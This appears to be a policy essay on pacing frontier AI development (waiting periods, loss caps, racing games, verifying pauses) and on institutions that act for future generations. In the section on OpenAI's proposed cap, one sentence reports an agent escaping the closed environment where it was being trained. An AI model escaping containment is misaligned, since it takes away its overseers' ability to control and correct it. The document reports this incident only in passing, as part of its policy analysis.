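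Whether the third premise holds depends on what the limit allows. A developer that can't train a larger model could spend the time on safety, or on finding better training methods and then make a bigger jump in capability when the limit ends. Most critics attack the fourth premise, and the answer to them is different for rival companies than for rival countries.

In the November essay, Amodei calls a field-wide pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. Two of the essay's five principles for a law concern speed. One would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the other would pace frontier AI development more generally.

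### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, compared with the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law. If safety knowledge grows at the rate in Gan's scenario, a model its developer holds for 14 days is about 4 percent less dangerous when the wait ends. A 60-day wait makes it 16 percent less dangerous, and a 90-day wait 22 percent. The longer wait also gives testers time to find a fault in that particular model, a benefit these figures leave out.

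A waiting period that applies only to sales does little to slow recursive self-improvement, because the developer can still use the model to build its successor. Extending the wait to research can slow it more. If each model normally takes three months to help produce the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to about three and a half months, and a 90-day wait doubles it. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Westover suggests banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, which is the same kind of rule with a wait at least twice as long.

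By the definitions above, Anthropic's delayed training run is a six-week pause by one company, which can end it whenever it likes. Fourteen days is a small enough sacrifice for Anthropic to make without being sure that others will do the same. In Gan's scenario, progress at full speed covers the second half of the capability scale in 90 days, so a developer that adopted a 90-day wait alone could fall far behind. Anthropic can therefore reasonably ask for a law stricter than its voluntary practice, although one might expect a company that believed its own warnings to go beyond two weeks.

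### OpenAI's proposed cap

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argues that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

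In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes judging a model by how well it predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token (a word or piece of a word).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50 percent and 12.5 percent to the two tokens that come next in a text. Their product is 6.25 percent, and the square root of that is 25 percent, the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this typical probability, or 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example. A better model has a lower loss.

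Pachocki gives OpenAI's losses on computer code that the company kept out of training. The other columns follow from them:

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

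Small improvements in prediction have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will come next. He suggests that developers stop at an agreed loss until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

A cap on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also covers progress from better algorithms. A developer that learned to train the same model with half the chips would still reach the cap. Developers already compute the loss routinely, so measuring it takes them almost no extra work.

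OpenAI's proposal gives no number for the first limit, names nobody to check it and sets no penalty for crossing it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on Pachocki's figures, which gave competitors useful information, but it is fair to the proposal as it stood in early December, because no developer could yet have broken it.

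### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

The main problem with capping loss is that loss reflects only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Kaplan's capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a third model, o3, has roughly the same loss and scores 149. If a law capped only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning,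 which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved over time 52 percent as fast as the best models did overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because the companies in the data had no cap to work around.

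Kaplan also warns that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train models, so they would be ready to advance quickly once the cap rose. This is the weakness in the third premise of the argument for pacing.

The numbers are hard to compare as well. Each company measures loss on its own code, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two developers' models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 25 percent. The developer that treats the word as one token records a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, to which its model gives 50 percent each, and records an average loss of 0.69 per token. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models would look much closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses more tokens per word.

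An outside body could make perplexity scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but this wouldn't solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity, and a workable cap would need at least one that covers the finished model.

Another option is to limit the computing power that developers use to improve their models, at any stage of training. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what such a limit should count in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then safety research would use up the allowance too. They exclude narrowly defined safety and product work, and accept that their definition will sometimes count harmless work as capability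 research. This is the right error to accept, because a company can appeal when its harmless work is counted, but capability research that is wrongly excluded may go unnoticed.

### When rivals slow down without an agreement

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit would ever slow down voluntarily. In their game, each company can change its speed at any time, from zero to a maximum, and safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable one is above the level that safety knowledge can handle.

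A company's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at a rate β. In the simplest version, the danger above the safe level is a constant hazard rate, and two cut-offs decide what happens:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies race and can't keep to a safe pace.
- If it is above (1 − g) × α, racing regardless of the danger no longer pays, and the companies can settle at the safe pace.
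- Between these two values, they may end up doing either.

Suppose full-speed progress adds 40 percentage points to the yearly growth of a company's profits, a rival's full-speed progress takes away 35, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed. When both companies race, each gains only 2.5 points of growth over the safe pace, because most of each company's gain comes at the other's expense. A hazard of 2.5 percent a year is enough to make both prefer slowing down together. But a company that slows down against a rival that never will gives up 20 points. So when the hazard is between 2.5 and 20 percent a year, each company would slow down if it expected the other to follow, and would race if it didn't.

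In that middle range, slowing down alone can be a mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up. Both stay safe if the rival then slows down too, but if it keeps racing, the company ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Public promises could affect whether both slow down, because a company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

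This result differs from that of Gan's racing model, in which three developers race despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, because the two models make different assumptions. Gan's developers fix their speed in advance and compete to reach a finish line, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies watch each other constantly, have no finish line, and can always retreat to a level with no danger. The more developers believe that building top-expert AI first brings a decisive prize, the more their race will resemble Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh also assume a completely safe level, which no developer has shown to exist for current models.

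### Models that rivals can't see

The companies in this game can slow down together because each would notice if the other sped up. But real developers can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay and find that in the middle range, the companies can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough, because a company that cheats gains a bigger lead the longer it can hide its progress.

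With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about four and a half months at a hazard of 3 percent a year. If the hazard is 4 percent, the limit rises to about 13 months, because a higher hazard makes cheating less attractive. If it is 2.5 percent, any delay restarts the race.

In the model, hidden systems are harmless until the company deploys them. But unreleased models have worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so in practice secrecy may hide part of the danger as well as the cheating. This is a strong reason to want embedded evaluators. It also makes publishing losses somewhat useful even if nobody ever agrees on a cap, because a rival that sees a sudden drop in the loss learns about a stronger model before it goes on sale.

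### If one developer slows down alone

In Gan's racing model, each of the three developers causes a third of the danger. If one stopped permanently and the others continued at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 60 percent. That is a large benefit from one company's decision, but the public would still face most of the risk, and the company would give up its chance of the prize. The other two might also hire its researchers and rent its chips.

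Anthropic's six-week delay could do more good if other AI companies copy it, as Amodei's "race to the top" predicts they will. But it will be hard to tell whether they have, because OpenAI had its own reasons for pausing in September.

### Can a country afford to slow down?

The most common objection to pacing is that China would overtake the United States. Gan studies this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a leading country and a follower six months behind.

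If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its lag. This is because 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start comes from copying or learning from the leader's work, but as it gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. Gan inferred the 81 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about a year, rather than measuring it.

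In this scenario, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and to 27 percent if both do, so the follower's cooperation adds little in the first year. The leader can't pause alone for longer than that without losing its lead, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

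These low figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for example with some form of defence. If the second country also finishes, relying on its own weaker safety research, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk. An agreement that ignores what happens after the pause could therefore achieve almost nothing.

A leader has more leeway if it slows down than if it stops. Gan finds that it can cut capability research from half of its computing power to about 0.9 percent and never fall behind. At very nearly that share, it would finish after about 47 months, just as the follower caught up. Gan's three domestic developers would choose a common rule that uses only 0.06 percent and takes 69 months, which would let a foreign rival take the lead. That alone could cause domestic companies and their government to disagree about the best pace.

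The form of the limit also matters. A monthly risk ceiling or a waiting period before using new models for research lowers the danger from the leader's own companies, but in Gan's scenario it raises the danger to the world. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up using models that are very capable but less carefully built. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this problem. The added danger is a serious argument against relying on a 60-to-90-day wait if China doesn't adopt something similar, though it depends on the assumption that the follower learns safety lessons half as fast as the leader.

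### Checking that both countries have stopped

A joint pause gives each country a reason to cheat. Gan illustrates it with the following values to one country, which are made up:

| | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **This country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does best by advancing secretly while the other waits, which is worth 3.2 if it goes undetected. If inspectors detect the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race, which is worth 1.0. If the chance of timely detection is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Fairly weak monitoring is therefore enough to deter cheating, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

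Gan's main finding is that monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so each month a follower that cheats needs less time to catch up with the paused leader, and inspectors have less time to detect the cheating. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and will pay no more than that for inspections.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
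|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

So this agreement lasts about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, the countries never sign. An agreement that also commits both countries to the same safety research lasts 25.5 months. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This somewhat supports Amodei's wish to keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China, although a country is less likely to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind.

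Gan's values for the two countries are not based on evidence, so the 19-month figure is only an illustration. The calculation also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss. In the same scenario, a leader that noticed nothing for three years would still reach top-expert AI first, because its research is so much faster. The deadline matters only if a country could use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

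Inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and check that large training runs happen only in places both sides have declared. Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the best technical methods don't work yet, but that physical inspections can often replace them. Baker is similarly hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), provided governments prepare early. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could extend quickly.

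Preparation is a small burden compared with a failed agreement, and Gan's results suggest that making inspections cheaper would help more than making a treaty longer. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than such a treaty. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which at least gives them some practice at telling each other about failures.

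### Computing power keeps growing during a pause

A pause can also delay AI progress by less than its own length. In Gan's scenario, developers keep adding chips during the pause, so research runs twice as fast after a year of waiting. A 12-month pause at the start delays the finish by only about five months, from month 18 to month 23, because the work then takes 11 months instead of 18. A two-year pause delays the finish by a little over a year and cuts the work to six and a half months.

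As opponents of a pause argue, pausing capability research makes the eventual advance more sudden if the pause simply ends. But a government could follow the pause with a limit that keeps research at its original pace. The objection is therefore a good reason to plan the restart before the pause begins.

### Competition law

In the United States, competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, cheap work would be unsafe. Developers who privately agreed to delay their models for safety would be relying on a similar argument. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

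The law allows a company to slow down by itself, say so publicly, and speed up again if its rivals do. American courts don't generally treat similar behaviour as illegal unless the companies have agreed on it. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's game don't need an agreement either, which may be why Pachocki's idea appeals to developers, since each could adopt the same limit separately. But without an agreement, any company could drop the limit. A statute that set the limit would avoid both this problem and the legal risk of an agreement.

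### Lost benefits

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so an extra year or two would be a long time for people who are already ill. If a one-year delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as it loses, the 51-point cut from the one-year pause in Gan's scenario is more than sixty times the required amount. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.8 percent should oppose the pause, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer living people than the delay would lose.

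Most people fall somewhere between these positions, and the choice of limit can reduce their disagreement. A cap or a waiting period delays only the benefits that need a stronger model. Existing models stay on sale, so hospitals and laboratories can keep finding uses for them. A speed limit also lets developers move chips from capability research to serving customers.

### Who should set the pace?

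Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, has asked who should set the pace. In the autumn of 2026, most of the people proposing limits were executives whose companies would be bound by them. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point". That "we" could mean a few companies or everyone affected by the result.

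Developers know the most about their models, but a limit on capability, like other safety rules, could protect them from new competitors. For example, a limit set at a pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic have already reached would do them little harm, but it would prevent a newcomer from overtaking them through better pretraining.

OpenAI's essay leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but does not say how. Scientists can estimate how much danger a given rate of AI progress creates, but how much of it to accept in return for earlier cures is a question of values, on which a chief scientist has no more authority than a patient. Developers could reasonably supply the measurements and propose a limit, but a public authority should set it, and someone outside the companies should check compliance.

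## Public bodies and funds that act for future generations

An elected government that set the pace of AI would answer to current voters, not to people born in 2080, who can't yet vote, sue a developer or bargain for more caution. Suppose a safety programme would halve a catastrophe risk of 1 percent a year. Over a four-year term, it would have about a 2 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Voters would see the programme's cost whether or not it prevented one, but they couldn't see a catastrophe that never happened.

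In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill sort the causes of this neglect into three groups, following a scheme from the collection *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries. Politicians may not know what a policy will do in thirty years. They may know, but care more about people they can meet. Or they may know and care but be unable to act, because an election is coming or the next government can undo what they start.

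Governments have tried to protect future generations through public bodies and savings funds. Advisory bodies publish opinions on a policy's long-term effects, but the government can ignore this advice. Other bodies can delay a policy, and some can veto it. Savings funds move part of a temporary gain out of the current budget so that people in the future can share it.

### Four proposals

John and MacAskill propose four reforms and think governments could adopt all but the last one now. The mildest is a research institute inside government that reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. It mainly addresses ignorance of those trends and effects, but a public report also makes it harder for a minister to claim that nobody saw a problem coming. The US Congress had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. Congress closed it even though it had produced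 750 studies and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

A futures assembly would be a permanent panel of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years, perhaps on a legislator's salary. Because they would not have to campaign or seek re-election, they would have little reason to favour quick results. The government could reject their advice, but it would be publicly rejecting a representative sample of its own voters. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly prompted the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, but its members were deciding for their own society. Members of a futures assembly would have the interests of living people, so it would work only if they took seriously their instructions to represent future generations.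 John and MacAskill cite only a little evidence that they would.

A posterity impact assessment would extend the environmental assessments that many governments already require. Legislators proposing a law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years would have to publish an estimate of those effects. The penalty for a harmful bill could be soft, such as embarrassment when opponents quote the estimate, or hard, such as an insurance premium that legislators pay to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill want these assessments to have no cut-off date and not to discount welfare merely because it comes later. A 2020 British bill that never became law would have required public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead.

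Under such a rule, the sponsors of the draft US bill to override state AI laws for three years would have had to estimate whether the bill made a catastrophe more likely. They could have picked favourable assumptions, as a developer can in a cost-benefit analysis, so an outsider would need to write or check the estimate.

The most ambitious proposal is a second legislative chamber that would represent future people and have to approve every law. A lottery would choose its members, some from among experts. The chamber would pursue long-term targets, and its members' pensions would depend on its results decades later. Later members could judge those results, knowing that their own successors would judge them.

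Delayed pensions are a poor defence against catastrophe, though. Suppose the chamber approves a technology that has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation and will otherwise make everyone rich. There is a 90 percent chance that the judges will find a prosperous country and award full pensions, and if the gamble fails, no judges will be left to withhold them. To discourage the gamble, the pension would have to depend on the risk that members accepted rather than on the outcome, and somebody would still have to estimate that risk. John and MacAskill call the chamber speculative and offer it mainly as an example of how far reform could go.

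### What four national bodies could do

Finland, Israel, Hungary and Wales have set up bodies to act for future generations. Most details in this table come from Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*.

| | Strongest power | Staff | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Drafts resolutions that bind the government if parliament passes them | 17 members of parliament and four officials | Permanent since 2000 |
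| Israel's commissioner, 2001 to 2006 | Could delay a bill | Up to four | Post left empty, then abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's commissioner, 2008 to 2011 | Could suspend official measures that harmed the environment until a legal review | 35 | Merged into a larger office |
| Wales's commissioner, from 2016 | Can investigate public bodies, which must answer recommendations | 27 | In its second term |

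The law let the Israeli commission delay bills but not veto them, although Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) list a veto among its powers in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*. According to the translation in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), committee chairs had to invite the commissioner to debates on bills he considered relevant and allow him "reasonable time", at his discretion, to collect data and prepare an opinion. Parliament could then vote as it liked. The power to delay mattered most for bills with a deadline, such as those affecting the budget, because a long enough wait could do almost as much damage as a veto.

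Shlomo Shoham, the former judge who held the post, rarely used this power openly. He thought it risked "antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). But an informal threat of delay helped him get a quick vote on a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. Of his office's 166 legislative initiatives, 93 succeeded, a high rate for such a small office, although nobody knows how many would have passed without the office's involvement.

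Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, had more power over officials and companies. He could demand confidential information, enter a site where irreversible damage was imminent, and ask the courts to review a law. In its first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It stopped a Budapest district from changing its development plan in a way that would have increased pollution, and it made a factory follow noise rules. Both decisions may benefit future residents, but they also helped people already living nearby, and an office that acts on complaints will tend to hear about harms to people who can complain.

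In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires most public bodies to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. They can reject the Future Generations Commissioner's recommendations if they publish their reasons. The best-known decision associated with the Act came in 2019, when the first minister rejected a motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. A planning inspector had supported the road, but the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so he might have made the same decision without the Act. Rose and Hoffmann give a more direct example of the Act's influence, in which the government followed the commissioner's advice and strengthened the rules that make health bodies plan for prevention.

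The Senedd's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a Welsh parliamentary committee's review of the Act's first ten years, found mixed results. Wales's auditor general had concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Environmental groups pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. One economist told the committee that the commissioner had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. Only Howe had used the commissioner's strongest power, a formal investigation known as a section 20 review. She used it only twice, although she said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough.

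Finland's committee has no comparable victory. Once per parliamentary term it responds to a government report on the future, and it also studies new technologies, including AI. Jones and colleagues find that governments have tended to adopt its responses. Rose and Hoffmann call its influence on concrete decisions indirect and weak, and note that it seldom challenges the government. Both findings can be true if the committee mostly recommends things that a government is willing to do.

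Finland has had more success in using elections to support long-term planning. Ministries aim to publish their assessments of the future about six months before a vote, so that parties can use them in their programmes. Senior officials then list the problems the next government will have to address, in time for the coalition talks.

### When the guardians became inconvenient

Shoham's term ended in 2006. The law called for a successor, but nobody was appointed, which stopped the commission's work without a vote. The Knesset formally abolished the post four years later. Members complained about the commission's cost, which was only about €400,000 a year, and about its power to interfere. One said the commission had gone beyond providing facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

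Hungary's parliament could remove Fülöp only by a two-thirds majority. That would have protected him from most governments, but Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. From January 2012 Fülöp was a deputy in a combined ombudsman's office, with a staff of four, according to Converge. He needed his superior's agreement to use his powers, and he resigned that September. Revenge is a possible motive, because he had come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government, but the reform merged all of Hungary's specialist commissioners and might have ended his separate office anyway.

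The Welsh commissioner has kept his office, but ministers control its budget. Section 20 reviews are expensive. His predecessor saved up for them, but a change in accounting rules has since stopped the office from holding reserves. The Senedd committee called this unacceptable and wanted parliament to take over the commissioner's appointment and funding. It also asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. The minister then in charge had told the committee she saw no need for stronger enforcement.

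A government can neutralise a guardian simply by giving it too few resources. In Malta, all the members of the Guardian of Future Generations resigned in April 2015 because they lacked the resources to do their job. The government later appointed new members, who have a budget of €70,000 a year.

### How Norway saves its oil money

A fund can protect future generations without anyone representing them. Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may spend, on average over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

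Suppose a country earns 1,000 units from oil and invests them at a real return of 3 percent. If it spends 100 a year, the money runs out in about 12 years. If it spends 30 a year, the original 1,000 stays intact and people a century later still receive 30 a year. If the country overestimates its return and spends 4 percent of the fund each year while earning 3 percent, the fund shrinks by about 1 percent a year and loses two-fifths of its value in 50 years.

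Norway's rule is a political agreement, and a parliamentary majority could drop it. It lets governments spend more in a bad year, as they did during the pandemic in 2020. It has probably lasted because it also benefits people alive today, whereas Shoham's commission offered current politicians mostly advice and delay. The fund covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of the state budget, so politicians who defend it are protecting money for services such as hospitals now as well as in the future.

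### The Windfall Clause

AI could also produce a windfall, but most of it would go to companies. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

| Profit, as a share of world economic output | Share of that band given away |
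|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion. Anthropic would have owed nothing in 2026, since even its annualized revenue in the second quarter was only about $46 billion. A company with $3 trillion in profit would give away about $371 billion, or 12 percent.

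The promise is a commitment device, and its expected cost is lowest before anyone knows which developer will win. A developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making $3 trillion gives up about $371 million in expectation. The same developer would find it far harder to sign once the money was arriving. If it had already signed, it would then have a strong reason to evade the promise, perhaps by moving profits to a company that hadn't signed. OpenAI dropped a similar promise, its cap on investors' returns, once enormous profits had become much easier to imagine.

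A windfall clause might slow the race slightly by making victory less valuable. In Gan's racing model, a clause that took half of every winner's prize would lower the racing threshold (the gain in survival needed to justify waiting a month) from 8.25 to 5.75 percent. That is still 23 times the threshold under a common rule, and the published schedule takes much less than half from most winners.

Saving the money does not by itself prevent a catastrophe, and the fund pays out only if people survive to receive it. If the chance of catastrophe were 75 percent, the fund would have a 25 percent chance of reaching its beneficiaries, however well its managers invested. Payments into the fund would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer makes these profits after building the dangerous system. A fund is a good answer to the fear that AI's owners will keep all its gains, or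 that one generation will spend them. But it is a form of weak sustainability, which assumes that money can make up for what is lost.

The same money can reduce risk if a government spends it on safety early enough. If a tax on AI raised $100 billion, investing it under Norway's rule would provide $3 billion a year indefinitely. With each of 8 billion lives valued at $10 million, spending the full $100 billion on safety research would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one in 800,000. A government worried about both problems could pay for safety work first and start saving once the most dangerous period had passed.

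### Can anyone speak for people who don't exist yet?

One objection to guardians is that nobody knows what future people will want. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, lists the difficulty of determining their precise interests as one reason governments neglect future people. Shoham responded by protecting their choices instead of guessing their wishes, so he concentrated on decisions that would leave them few options. Rose (2016) goes further in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, arguing that present people will always affect later ones and so could never leave them entirely free to determine their own lives.

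The objection that a guardian can't know what future people will want is weak when the risk is catastrophe. A guardian doesn't need to know people's tastes in 2080 to know that they would rather not live under AI systems they can't control. The objection is much stronger when a guardian has to choose between a small risk and large benefits. Future people might be glad we took an extra 1 percent of risk if it ended most diseases 20 years sooner, and no expert can ask them. This is a reason to give a guardian of AI a narrow task, such as preventing irreversible losses, and to leave the other trade-offs to elected politicians.

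Guardians also tend to shift their attention toward living people, who can thank them. Shoham agreed to speak for today's children as well as the unborn. Wales defines future generations as people not yet born, but Rose and Hoffmann find that its commissioners' reports also prominently feature today's young people and the later lives of today's adults. Including living people makes the work more popular, and their interests often coincide with those of future generations. The two conflict when living people would gain from a gamble whose harm would fall mostly on their descendants.

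Legitimacy is harder to settle, because future people cannot choose or remove a guardian as voters can with their representatives. In separate chapters of *Institutions for Future Generations*, Anja Karnein asks whether anyone can represent future generations, and Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla ask whether an ombudsman for them would be legitimate and just. In another chapter, Michael MacKenzie proposes a randomly selected chamber with a general remit. Its members would not claim to speak for future people, but they would be freer to look further ahead because they would never face re-election.

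The objection is much weaker against delay than against a veto. When a guardian makes parliament wait three months and publish a reply, elected politicians still decide. A veto would let an unelected guardian overrule them permanently on a question the guardian might get wrong.

### Too weak to matter or too strong to last

John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that powerful guardians for future generations are currently too partisan to survive a change of government, and they recommend starting with weaker ones. But Malta's guardian and some of the Welsh evidence suggest that governments ignore weaker guardians, so if both conclusions are right, neither kind would work.

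The evidence for this dilemma is thin. It rests on two strong bodies, and Hungary's ended as part of a general rewriting of the constitution. The Office of Technology Assessment could only advise, and it was closed anyway. Finland's committee has lasted since 1993, but its members are politicians from every party, so parliament would have to abolish part of itself to get rid of it. Jones and colleagues also credit the broad support the committee had from the start, but Hungary's office began with a nearly unanimous vote, so early support is not enough.

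AI also changes how much a guardian's survival matters. Jones and colleagues treat longevity as essential, which makes sense for soil, pensions or the climate. Shoham's commission lasted five years and had a real power of delay throughout. That is more than three times as long as the 18-month race in Gan's main scenario. A strong body that makes enemies and loses its powers after one term might do more about this danger than a gentle one that lasts for decades. But it would have to start quickly. Finland's committee took seven years to become permanent, and the Welsh commissioner's main report comes out about every five years.

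A guardian for AI could avoid some of the earlier failures. The outgoing guardian could stay in office until parliament appointed a successor, so that a vacancy wouldn't end the work. Parliament could set aside funding for the whole term at the start, including a reserve for investigations. The guardian could have the power to delay a model's release or training for, say, 60 days, unless two-thirds of parliament voted to end the delay. A government with a majority like Orbán's could still remove all these protections, but it would have to do so openly, while the guardian explained to the public why it wanted the model delayed.
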